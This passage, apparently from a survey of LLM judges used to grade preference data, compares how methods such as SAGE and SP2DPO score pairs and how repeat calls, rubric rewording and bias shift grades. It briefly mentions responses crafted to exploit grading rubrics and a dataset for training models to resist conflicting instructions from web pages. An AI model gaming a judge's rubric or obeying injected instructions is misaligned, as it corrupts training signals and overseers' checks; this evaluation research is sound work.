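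The judging method may increase the overlap further. The prompt covers all five dimensions, so the judge probably rates them together, and a bad impression on one can affect its rating of the next. Ties could also increase the overlap. Averages of five whole-number scores move in steps of 0.2, so thousands of pairs must share a few possible gaps. If Lee and colleagues broke ties in the same order for every dimension, the same pairs would tend to appear in each selection.

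Researchers could test this by taking correct traces and damaging one thing at a time, for example by replacing a valid step with an invalid one while leaving the plan intact. If the strategy rating fell as far as the step-coherence rating, the judge would not be separating the two. Until someone runs this test, developers selecting the pairs with the largest gaps should treat strategy and step coherence as nearly interchangeable. The same caution applies to Lee and colleagues' finding that step coherence was the most consistently useful dimension for choosing training pairs.

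### Magnitude and confidence in SP2DPO

SP2DPO is a version of DPO in which the judge's labels determine how strongly each pair affects training. The judge reads the prompt and both responses, which carry the names "Winner" and "Loser", and returns three things:

- Category: the main kind of difference between the responses, chosen from safety, factuality, instruction, reasoning, helpfulness and style.
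- Magnitude: the size of that difference, from 0 to 1.
- Confidence: how reliable the judgment is, from 0 to 1, including whether the winner is objectively better.

The rubric has no separate grade for the loser's quality.

Its instructions for choosing a category can conflict. The category is defined as the one with the most pronounced difference, but if several apply, the judge must choose the one that comes first in the list above. If the loser contains a small factual error and also ignores most of the user's instructions, the judge would choose instruction by the definition but factuality by the list order. The choice can also change the magnitude, which the judge measures within the chosen category.

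The categories would add little for the mathematics pairs in SAGE. Every rejected solution in SAGE has a wrong final answer, and He et al. include numerical errors and invalid conclusions under factuality, which comes before reasoning in the list. A judge that followed the order would probably put nearly all of the rejected solutions under factuality.

#### From two numbers to β

SP2DPO multiplies magnitude by confidence and uses the result to set β for the pair:

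$$\beta = 0.03 + 0.27 \times (\text{magnitude} \times \text{confidence})$$

The formula for β uses the magnitude and the confidence but not the category, and its result ranges from 0.03 to 0.30. If the magnitude is 0.6 and the confidence is 0.5, their product is 0.3, so β = 0.03 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.111.

Very different judgments can produce the same β. A small difference graded with full confidence (magnitude 0.3, confidence 1) gives 0.111, and so does a very large difference graded with low confidence (magnitude 1, confidence 0.3). A developer might want to keep the first pair and have a person check the second. They can separate the two only because SP2DPO stores magnitude and confidence individually as well as using their product.

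A larger β gives a pair more weight at the start of training but can give it less later. Let $d$ be the increase in the chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same increase for the rejected response. The pair's margin is $\beta d$, and the loss pushes $d$ upwards with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$.

| Value of $d$ | Strength at β = 0.111 | Strength at β = 0.300 |
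|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.014 |

At first, the pair with the higher β pushes 2.7 times as hard. The two pairs push equally at a $d$ of about 6.7, and by $d = 10$ the higher-β pair pushes only half as hard as the other, because its margin has reached 3, where the loss is nearly flat. A low β therefore reduces the influence of a doubtful pair early on, but not necessarily throughout training. No set of fixed weights on the pairs' losses can reproduce the effect of varying β, as He and colleagues prove.

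#### Three prompts and three judges

He et al. wrote three versions of the prompt. The first presents the judge as a cautious auditor and limits its confidence when the preference is debatable. The second has the judge assess how much a model could learn from the pair, and whether slightly improving the rejected response would reverse the preference. The third has the judge compare the two responses directly. Three judges, Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, answered all three versions, for a total of nine calls for each of the 59,960 pairs in the final dataset.

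For each judge, SP2DPO takes the median of the three products and converts it to a β. It then averages the three judges' values. To explain why they chose the median, He and colleagues give the example of the products 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90, where one extreme answer raises the mean to 0.34 but the median is 0.06. However, the final β does not show how much the products disagreed. The paper suggests lowering β when the prompts disagree, but does not test this.

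They report no agreement rate for the whole dataset. They do print all nine answers for six example pairs, summarised here.

| Task in the example | Category labels | Range of the nine products | Final β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to find a turkey vulture to ride | 9 safety | 0.81–0.93 | 0.257 |
| How to bring a solution's pH close to zero | 9 factuality | 0.81–1.00 | 0.294 |
| Whether palak paneer is a main course | 9 instruction | 0.81–1.00 | 0.291 |
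| Whether one sentence implies another | 8 reasoning, 1 factuality | 0.32–0.72 | 0.189 |
| Show a picture of a dog | 8 helpfulness, 1 style | 0.05–0.24 | 0.059 |
| Rewrite a sentence | 9 style | 0.05–0.24 | 0.067 |

In these examples, 52 of the 54 category labels match the majority. The judges also separate the large differences from the small ones. But He and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate the categories, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower.

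The wording of the prompt can matter a lot, as the sentence pair shows. GPT-5-mini gave the pair a confidence of 0.9 with all three prompts, but a magnitude of 0.7 with the first, 0.35 with the second and 0.8 with the third. Used alone, the second prompt would have produced a β of 0.115 and the third a β of 0.224.

The same pair casts doubt on the judges' ability to question a label. The task is to decide whether "beginning organization" implies "starting organization". The natural answer is yes, but both responses answer no, and the winner bases its answer on a sentence about a journalist that isn't in the task. It is hard to see why the winner would be objectively better, yet all nine confidence scores are 0.7 or higher. The word "Winner" in the prompt may have led the judges to look for reasons to support the label.

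The dog pair shows a different problem with confidence, which is that the rubric uses one number for two kinds of certainty. In both responses, the assistant says it can't show images and suggests searching for one. GPT-5-mini gave a magnitude of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.9 with the second prompt, apparently reflecting certainty that the difference was tiny. Qwen-Max gave a confidence of only 0.4 with the first prompt, perhaps reflecting doubt that the winner was better. The product of magnitude and confidence is small either way here, but with a larger magnitude the choice of meaning could change β considerably.

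### A two-judge check that keeps or discards pairs

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) uses judges to check the quality of a preference dataset. The dataset is for training a model to decide which instruction to follow when two conflict, for example when text from a web page contradicts the developer's rules. In each pair, the chosen response follows the instruction with higher priority and the rejected response follows the other.

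A program first removes defective pairs, including those whose two responses are nearly identical in wording. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then independently grade a 15% sample. For each pair, each model rates the correctness of the chosen response, the clarity of the rejected response, the distinctiveness of the two responses and the realism of the scenario from 1 to 5, and recommends whether to keep the pair.

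| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Keep | Both judges say to keep the pair, and all eight scores are at least 3 |
| Send to a person | The judges disagree about keeping the pair |
| Discard | Both judges say not to keep it, or any score is 1 |

These rules leave some cases unresolved. If both judges choose to keep a pair but one gives a score of 2, none of the three rules applies. If the judges disagree and one score is 1, two rules apply. A developer who copies the scheme should add a rule for each case.

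"Clarity" here describes the rejected response alone, while in SAGE it describes the preference. Bolliger and Jäger don't define it, but it probably means how plainly the response follows the wrong instruction. If so, a high score is good for training because the violation is obvious. The score would be closer to SAGE's clarity label than to its score for rejected reasoning, which is high when a wrong solution is coherent.

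SAGE's clarity label mixes a response's distinctiveness with how visible its error is. Scoring distinctiveness separately avoids this. For example, the earlier solution that reaches 68 by an unusual method could score high for distinctiveness and low for the visibility of its error.

The training loss doesn't use the judges' scores and depends instead on the priorities of the two conflicting instructions. The judges also scored only 15% of the pairs, so the check can estimate how common bad pairs are but can remove only those in the sample.

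### Comparing two responses or scoring them separately

The table sets these methods beside SAGE.

| Method | What the judge reads | What it returns | How it can dispute the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Both solutions, with the correct one identified | Three-level clarity label and a score from 1 to 5 | It can't |
| Absolute score gap | Depends on the source of the scores | Two scores, reduced to one number | The absolute value hides any reversal |
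| Lee and colleagues | One trace, without its label | Five ratings from 1 to 5 | By rating the rejected trace higher |
| He and colleagues | Both responses, labelled | Category, magnitude and confidence | By giving low confidence |
| Bolliger and Jäger | Both responses, labelled | Four scores from 1 to 5 and a keep decision | By giving a low correctness score or voting against keeping the pair |

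If a judge scores each trace separately, a developer can pair a rated trace with any other without rating it again, as Lee and colleagues could with the s1-3B traces. But a score for a single response can't show how similar it is to another response. A judge has to see both to notice that one solution is a near copy of the other with a single number changed.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) provides evidence in favour of comparison. On legal tasks, it reports a rank correlation of 0.908 for comparisons but only 0.150 for rubric scores. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree, with 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

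The difference is probably smaller in mathematics. Legal work can be good or bad in many ways at once, and there is often no single answer to check. A mathematical solution usually goes wrong at a particular step, and a judge can use a rubric to look for it. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that separate scores can work reasonably well. Across their six chosen models, the step-coherence gap has a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores on the 2024 AIME school competition and 0.77 with scores on the easier MATH-500. But these figures cover only six models, and each gap is an average over thousands of pairs, so errors that cancel out in the average could still make the grade of a single pair wrong.

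The legal result also concerns the order of responses. For the mathematics pairs in SAGE, the answer check already shows which solution is better, so ordering them more accurately would add little. The warning about rubric scores matters more for grading the quality of the rejected solutions, because they all have wrong answers and the answer check can't rank them.

A developer could instead rank the rejected solutions by having the judge read two at a time and choose the one with more coherent reasoning. Comparing all 4,134 solutions in SAGE with one another would take about 8.5 million calls, but ten comparisons per solution would take about 20,700. That is five times as many calls as SAGE made, and would cost about $15 at the same price per call. However, the two solutions could be for different problems, and a judge might find it hard to compare a failed geometry proof with a failed counting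 argument.

### Categories, numbers and disputed labels

With numeric grades, a developer can rank pairs, take medians and choose any cut-off. But the grades may look more precise than the judge is. In He and colleagues' six examples, the judge could choose any value from 0 to 1, but 52 of the 54 magnitudes are multiples of 0.05.

The training method's use of a grade matters more than the precision of the judge's scale. In SAGE, one extra point for the rejected solution can move a pair from the easy pool to the hard pool. In SP2DPO, raising the product of magnitude and confidence from 0.30 to 0.35 raises β only from 0.111 to about 0.125. This gradual rule limits the effect of small grading errors. SAGE could also use a gradual rule, for example by making each pair's probability of selection change smoothly with its score.

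Several grades are more useful than one if they lead to different decisions. Distinctiveness and error visibility are good candidates for separate grades, because a developer may want rejected solutions that differ from the chosen ones and have subtle errors, but not near copies with obvious errors. Strategy and step coherence are weaker candidates because grading on either one selects almost the same pairs.

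If a dataset may contain labelling errors, it is worth letting the judge flag labels as doubtful. The sentence example suggests that a confidence score is not enough when the prompt names the preferred response. Lee and colleagues avoid this influence by not showing the judge the label. In mathematics, though, such a judge may score a wrong solution higher because it failed to detect the error, so a reversed score is a reason to recheck the pair but should not automatically overturn the label.

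## Whether the grades hold when the call is repeated or the rubric changed

A reversed score can also be an accident. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so a judge may grade the same solution differently on a second call. Its grades may also change when a developer rewords the rubric. SAGE labels each pair with one call and one prompt, so its labels alone can't reveal either kind of change. None of the studies in this section tested SAGE's rubric, and most used chat responses, summaries or exam answers. Applying their results to SAGE's High/Medium/Low clarity label and its score from 1 to 5 is therefore inference.

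### How often a second call changes the grade

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models score the responses to 5,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data, ten times each. The models scored one response at a time, without a reference answer, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). The most consistent models gave their own most common score in 70% to 80% of runs, and the least consistent did so in 40% to 50%.

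Newer models mostly grade more consistently when the call is repeated. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models grade a sample of items three times and counted how often two runs gave different scores.

| Judge | Summaries, scored 1 to 5 | Medical answers, criterion met or not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
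| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 2.5% |

Haiku ran at temperature 0, which makes a model take the most likely word every time. This makes grades more repeatable but doesn't guarantee identical ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran seven judges twice at temperature 0 with the same prompts, and exact agreement between the two runs ranged from 64% to 98%. One likely cause is small numerical differences between runs on a server, which can change one word of the judge's reasoning and then everything after it.

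The rubric also affects repeatability. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, re-ran DeepSeek-V3, the model named as SAGE's judge, with rubrics from several sources. The winning response changed in 13.9% of cases with the most consistent rubric and 37.8% with the least consistent. Their pairs came from general chat data, where the better response is often a matter of taste, so grades may be more repeatable for pairs with a known mathematical answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 regrade exam answers, mostly against official marking guidance, and 73% of the repeated grades were identical. Luna's scores for the same answer typically varied by 8% of full marks at low reasoning effort but only 4% at high effort.

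Random changes in scores between runs can enlarge SAGE's hard pool, much as a more generous judge would, because far more High-clarity pairs have a score of 2 than 3. If a second run raised a tenth of these scores by one point and lowered another tenth by one point, about 173 pairs would enter the hard pool and about 22 would leave it.

The Low clarity label is the most vulnerable to changes between runs because only 59 pairs have it. If a second run moved just 2% of the other 4,075 pairs into Low, those roughly 80 pairs would outnumber the original 59. Overall agreement between the two runs could still look excellent, because most pairs are High. At the price Wu and colleagues paid, a developer could label the whole dataset again for about $3 and check the agreement for each label separately.

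### Scores that bunch together

Girrbach and colleagues also found that their judges used only a small part of the scale. Some judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, which left little room to score the chosen responses higher, and many pairs tied. The table shows how often two of the judges scored the chosen response strictly higher than the rejected one. GPT-4 picked the chosen responses, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4.

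| Judge and scale | Chosen response ahead | Tie | Rejected response ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A longer scale reduces ties, but it doesn't necessarily add information. InternLM tied about half as often on the 10-point scale as on the shorter one, but the pairs it no longer tied were split almost equally between right and wrong orderings. Llama gained more than twice as many right orderings as wrong ones. For five of the 12 judges, the longer scale added more wrong orderings than right ones.

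SAGE's scores bunch at the other end, with almost 80% at 1 or 2. Girrbach and colleagues' judges were given one fluent response and nothing to compare it with, while SAGE's judge is told from the start that the solution is wrong. In both cases, this starting information probably pulls the scores toward one end. As a result, SAGE's five-point scale works more like a two- or three-point scale. Extending it to ten points would be worthwhile only if the judge could repeat the finer distinctions on a second run. The clarity labels are also bunched, though less severely, with 73% of the pairs sharing one of the three values.

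### How noise enters a score gap

A score gap contains the errors of two scores. If the errors have standard deviations $\sigma_c$ for the chosen response and $\sigma_r$ for the rejected one, and a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the gap has the standard deviation

$$\sigma_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_c\sigma_r}$$

If the errors on the two scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the error on the gap between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25} \approx 0.71$. If the errors also follow a bell curve, a true gap of 1 vanishes or reverses about 8% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a true gap of 2.

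Errors that affect both scores equally cancel out in the gap between them. A judge that scores every response one point too high still gets every gap right, as long as neither score reaches the top of the scale. Errors in opposite directions add up, for example when a judge sees both responses and exaggerates the contrast between them.

| Correlation between the two errors | Error of the gap | Chance that a true gap of 1 vanishes or reverses |
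|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.3% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 7.9% |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 12.4% |

Averaging several runs reduces random error. Lee and colleagues averaged five runs per trace, which would cut an independent error of 0.71 in the gap to 0.32. A true gap of 1 would then disappear less than 0.1% of the time. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that the judge repeats in every run, such as missing the same invalid step.

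Taking the absolute value of the gap also inflates clarity when two responses are equally good. Their clarity should be 0, but with an error of 0.71 it averages 0.56, because errors in either direction count as positive. Selecting the pairs with the largest measured gaps also favors pairs whose gaps were widened by error. If true gaps vary with a standard deviation of 1, a pair that measures 1.5 points above the average gap has a true gap only about 1 point above it. A developer can see this effect by rescoring the selected pairs and checking how much their gaps shrink.

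SAGE doesn't subtract scores, so its quality score carries one error instead of two.

### When comparisons contradict scores, or each other

A judge can score response A above response B and then prefer B when it sees the two together. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used a benchmark of 650 questions to measure how often this happens. The benchmark is also called SAGE but is unrelated to Wu and colleagues' method. Each question has six answers. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability, and in the hard set, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

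GPT-5's separate scores matched its direct comparisons for 77.7% of the easy pairs and 41.5% of the hard ones, and no other judge did better on either set. For the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, the two matched on only 53.1% of the easy pairs. GPT-5's 41.5% isn't far above chance, since the result can be a win, a loss or a tie. Ties probably explain much of the mismatch, because two similar answers can easily get the same whole-number score, while a direct comparison encourages the judge to pick a winner.

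A judge may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking can fit. Feng and colleagues had each judge compare all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, giving 30 verdicts, and counted the fewest that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For that version of DeepSeek-V3, the average was 2.4 verdicts on the easy set and 7.4 on the hard set.

Most of those changes come from inconsistent verdicts on the same pair of answers rather than from circular preferences. On the hard set, 46.7% of DeepSeek-V3's verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places, through position effects or chance. Each such pair needs at least one correction, which accounts for 7.0 of the 7.4 changes per question. Purely circular preferences add only about 0.4 per question, and almost none on the easy set. Unstable verdicts between answers of similar quality are therefore the larger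 problem.

Circles can't arise in SAGE's labels, because the judge never compares one pair with another. They could arise if a developer ranked the rejected solutions by comparing them two at a time. Many of those solutions are probably close in quality, like the answers in the hard set, so the order within large groups would be mostly noise. The judge's version would matter too. On hard mathematics questions, swapping the order of the answers changed 49.0% of verdicts from the March version of DeepSeek-V3 but 21.4% from V3.1.

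Feng and colleagues tried having the judge write a rubric for each question once and reuse it for every pair of answers. This reduced the instability under swapping by 16.1%, which suggests that the judge otherwise changes its criteria from pair to pair. Written descriptions for SAGE's scores from 1 to 5 might also help. Panels of three different models, like the ensemble in SP2DPO, were usually a little more stable than their best member. Debates between copies of one model usually made the verdicts less stable.

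### Averaging over the judge's score distribution

A single score doesn't show how close the judge came to choosing another. Before writing a score, the judge assigns a probability to each possible one, and a developer can average the scores, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one solution a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 2. Both get a 3 if the judge writes the most likely score, but their weighted averages are 3.4 and 2.6.

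*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average score with the most likely score, using four models from 2024. The average agreed with the labels of two preference benchmarks more often in 92 of 120 cases. It was particularly useful for breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark, and the average identified the preferred response in 72% of those pairs.

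Averaging helps less when the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation before scoring single responses, the standard deviation of its score distribution on the same benchmark fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, because the explanation had already committed the model to a score. But when a judge has to find a mathematical error, removing the reasoning would probably hurt the grades more than averaging would help them.

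SAGE's prompt asks for the clarity label before any explanation, so the label's probabilities should still reflect some of the judge's uncertainty. A developer could use them to assign pairs to pools more gradually, treating a pair with a 55% chance of High and a 45% chance of Medium differently from one with a 99% chance of High. The quality score comes after the analysis, so its distribution is probably narrow, and the developer would learn more from repeated calls.

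How well the method works also depends on the model. Girrbach and colleagues found that weighted averages lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 14B's pairwise preferences from 74% to 64%. Some providers don't release the probabilities needed for the average, but a developer can approximate the average by sampling several scores.

### Two opposite faults in following a rubric

A judge can wrongly change its grades when a developer rewords, renumbers or reorders the rubric without changing its meaning, or fail to change them when the meaning changes. A judge that ignored the rubric and labelled every pair High would give the same grades under any rewording, so stability alone is poor evidence that a judge follows the rubric. SAGE's prompt would need tests with both kinds of change.

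| Change to SAGE's prompt | What a faithful judge would do |
|---|---|
| Describe Low first and High last | Keep every label |
| Replace "obviously flawed" with "plainly wrong" | Keep every label |
| Make 1 the most coherent score and 5 the least | Change 1 to 5, 2 to 4, and so on |
| Ask how well hidden the error is instead of how obvious | Swap High and Low |

### Renumbering the scale in reverse

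Kim and colleagues tested whether a judge's scores depend on what each score means or on the number itself. They reversed the numbering, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", and kept the criteria the same. They then converted the new scores back and counted exact matches with the originals. Since a judge's scores may vary even with the same prompt, they compared this agreement with the agreement between two identical runs.

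| Judge, grading summaries from 1 to 5 | Same prompt twice | Numbering reversed | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

The middle column shows equal robustness for Gemma and GPT-5.4, but Gemma almost always repeats its scores when the prompt stays the same, so the new numbering must have caused most of the changes in its scores. Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark tested, and by more than two percentage points in 30.

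On the summaries, six of the seven judges lost the most agreement when grading coherence or relevance, and the least when checking factual consistency with the source. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the number when it can check a response against something outside it, although some of their other results don't fit this. SAGE's quality score asks for coherence and depth, and the correct solution is little help in judging either, so the score's numbers may influence the judge more than the developer intended.

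SAGE's scale is also unusual because a 5 goes to a wrong solution. A 5 more often marks a good answer, which may be another reason judges gave so many scores of 1 and 2. Describing each score might not solve the problem, since one of the benchmarks describes every level from 1 to 5, and its losses were about as large as those for summaries, where the prompt explained only the two ends of the scale.

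The clarity label uses words instead of numbers, but the words could have a similar effect. "High" usually suggests something good, but here it marks the pairs with the worst rejected solutions. Names such as "obvious", "noticeable" and "hidden" would describe the error directly.

Kim and colleagues also averaged the scores from both scale directions, which improved agreement with human ratings over a single run in 13 of 14 cases. But when they compared this with averaging two runs in the same direction, which is fairer, mixing directions didn't clearly beat both same-direction averages in any of 20 settings. Most of the benefit seems to come from the second run, so reversing the scale is more useful for detecting the effect of scale direction than for correcting it.

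### Rewording and reordering the criteria

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, gave GPT-4o mini each rubric as written, with its criteria in reverse order, and reworded. The model graded two kinds of student essay, summaries, and sentences generated from structured data. Agreement with human scores tended to shift more for methods that relied directly on the raw rubric. The shifts were smaller where the rubric was short and simple.

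This measure can miss some instability, because two versions of a rubric could produce scores that match human scores equally well overall but differ on many individual essays. Roy and colleagues compared the scores directly. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average rank correlation between scores before and after a paraphrase ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the source of the rubric. Even at 0.70, many responses change order.

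For SAGE, rewording the rubric is probably a greater risk to the quality score than to the clarity label in clear cases. The score is defined only by the words "coherence" and "depth", so a paraphrase such as "logical flow and thoroughness" could change how the judge balances the two. The clarity label has a description for each level, but it combines two questions, and a small change of emphasis could change which one the judge answers.

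### Reversing what the criterion means

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for the opposite fault, a judge keeping its verdict when the rubric's meaning changes. They used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria written by clinicians. Mistral-7B, a small model, rewrote the criteria for 1,000 conversations to mean the opposite, and another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged the same answers under both versions. A judge that followed the criteria should have flipped its verdict every time. Qwen flipped in 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and in 32.2% for answers from Llama.

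These figures may overstate the fault. In 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases, the verdict was "not met" for both the original criterion and its reversal, which can be correct. For example, if "gives the right starting dose" is changed to "gives a wrong starting dose", an answer that mentions no dose meets neither criterion. Bagaria and colleagues checked the rewritten criteria by hand, but an answer can still meet neither version even when the reversal is careful.

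In a second test, which doesn't depend on reversing a criterion, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy each criterion and another to violate it. Across 493 such pairs, Qwen accepted 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so Qwen responded to the content, but weakly. Some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, and results from a single small judge from 2024 are weak evidence about current models.

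Stronger models can still misgrade a negative criterion. Han and Kim describe a criterion that a response meets only if it contains no follow-up questions for the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had broken this rule, but recorded the criterion as met.

Both of SAGE's scales make that mistake easy, since a label of "High" means a bad solution and a score of 5 means a wrong one. If the judge sometimes used "Low" to mean a poor solution, that would also explain why 39 of the 59 Low-clarity pairs have a quality score of only 2. A person could check this by reading those 39 pairs. Asking the judge to restate its label in words, such as "the error is easy to see", would also reveal a reversal.

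### Taking the rubric away

Lin removed the rubric in two steps. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded the answers. Lin measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. It is 1 if the judges are interchangeable.

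Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and essentially unchanged, at 0.888, when Lin removed the criteria and score levels but kept the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and average scores rose by about 7% of full marks. The judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves, but they lost most of that ability on questions they could check only against the official answer.

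This differs from Shi and colleagues' finding that a reference answer helped much more when the prompt explained how to use it. Their tasks were open-ended, whereas many of Lin's exam questions had a definite answer. Lin's experiment is also small, and no human examiner marked the answers.

SAGE's judge is given a correct solution, which should help it locate the error in much the same way an official answer would. When the error is plain, the wording of the High, Medium and Low levels may therefore matter less than it seems. The correct solution is less useful for the quality score, because the judge has to rate the reasoning apart from its conclusion. Lin's essays may be a closer comparison for that score. At every level of guidance, the judges gave all the essays on a question nearly the same score, either because the essays were equally good or because the judges couldn't tell them apart,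 so the experiment is no reason to leave the scores from 1 to 5 without descriptions.

Lin's results partly support Wu and colleagues' view that the choice of judge isn't critical. In the main experiment with 24 questions, differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained only 0.2%. But that finding is about how correct an answer is, whereas SAGE measures how good a wrong answer is.

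### Fixing the scoring specification

Hong and colleagues' remedy for unstable rubrics is a method named RULERS, which has three steps:

1. A model turns the rubric into a checklist with score boundaries and rules for evidence. The checklist then stays the same for every text.
2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. A program checks the citations where it can.
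3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 examples with human scores, converts the results to the human scale.

On one set of essays, RULERS raised GPT-4o mini's weighted kappa with human scores from 0.46 to 0.71. Part of this gain came from the third step, since applying a similar conversion to the judge's ordinary scores raised kappa to 0.54. Fixing the checklist contributed less. When the checklist wasn't fixed, agreement fell on all four tasks by 0.02 to 0.07, but each drop was small enough to be sampling error.

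SAGE could adopt the idea by replacing "coherence and depth" with a few fixed questions. The judge could report whether the solution has a workable plan, whether it uses all the given conditions, and where the first invalid step occurs. A program could then confirm that the quoted step appears in the solution. The third step would require people to grade about 200 rejected solutions.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed specification also preserves any flaw in the original rubric. SAGE already uses the same prompt for every pair, and freezing that prompt would keep two questions combined in one clarity label. The developer would also have to keep the same version of the judge, because a new model may apply the same checklist differently.

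### Auditing and repairing a rubric

PReMISE, the method of Roy and colleagues, audits a rubric by testing the judge that uses it. It checks how the criteria are structured, how reliable the scores are, how well they match human preferences, and how well they resist bad responses written to earn a high score. No source of rubrics did best on every measure. The rubrics whose winners changed least across repeated runs had the lowest correlation after a paraphrase.

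The method then has two ways to repair the rubric. The first keeps only criteria on which the responses people preferred tend to score higher, which raised the judges' accuracy on new pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%. The second rewrites criteria that a bad response can exploit. This cut the rate of successful exploits from 46.4% to 36.0% but made the rubric slightly less repeatable, with the share of winners that changed on a repeated run rising from 26.3% to 27.4%. A more aggressive version cut the exploit rate to 29.9% but raised that share to 31.3%.

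A structural audit would probably flag both of SAGE's scales, because the clarity label measures more than one thing and the quality score lacks concrete conditions for high and low scores. The first repair would be less useful because it relies on human preferences between responses, and the correct solution is already known in SAGE. The developer would need human grades for clarity and quality instead. The judge also has to be capable enough to benefit, since Qwen3-32B did worse with the first repair's rubrics than with no rubric.

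### Clarifying the points on which judges disagree

Han and Kim tried to repair rubrics without human labels. They split each rubric into clauses, had five judges apply them to a small set of examples, and found the clauses the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

On summaries, the clarified rubric raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but handles more than two raters. The control edits left agreement almost unchanged, so it mattered that the clarifications targeted the disputed clauses. But agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical answers and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim set in advance.

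The clearer rubric didn't make every judge more repeatable either. Two runs of GPT-6 Luna disagreed less often on the summaries than before, but disagreement between two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 8.6% to 11.3%.

Judges can agree on the wrong reading of an unclear rule. If a clause has two possible meanings, rewriting it to state either one will make the judges agree more. For example, a model could rewrite SAGE's clarity label to ask only how different the two solutions look, or only how hard the error is to find. Agreement would probably rise in both cases, but only the second version would suit SAGE's purpose. Similarly, a rewrite of the quality score could settle on coherence or on depth. Disagreement among judges can show a developer which parts of a rubric to clarify, but not which meaning people had in mind, so the developer has to choose the meaning and check it against some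 human grades.

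## Biases that tilt the grades

Judges can also agree because they share a bias, such as a tendency to mark down every untidy solution. In SAGE, a bias can move a pair to an easier or harder pool, depending on which of the two labels it affects.

### Knowing which solution is wrong

SAGE tells its judge which solution is correct before it grades. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) covers two human biases that could arise here. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic.

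Hindsight bias would push the clarity grade towards High. Once a judge knows that 83 is the wrong count, the missing subtraction looks like a mistake anyone would notice. Belief bias would push the quality score down, because a wrong answer makes the steps before it look worse. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes the opposite fault, where judges overlook a broken step because the final result is right.

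SAGE has many low scores and few Low clarity labels, which fits this account, but the same pattern would appear if most of the rejected solutions really were poor.

#### Labels that say nothing about quality

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels alone can change a judge's verdict. Five small open models compared two summaries of the same document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little real difference between them. The prompt labelled one summary as a language model's work and the other as an older summarising program's, and the labels were then swapped.

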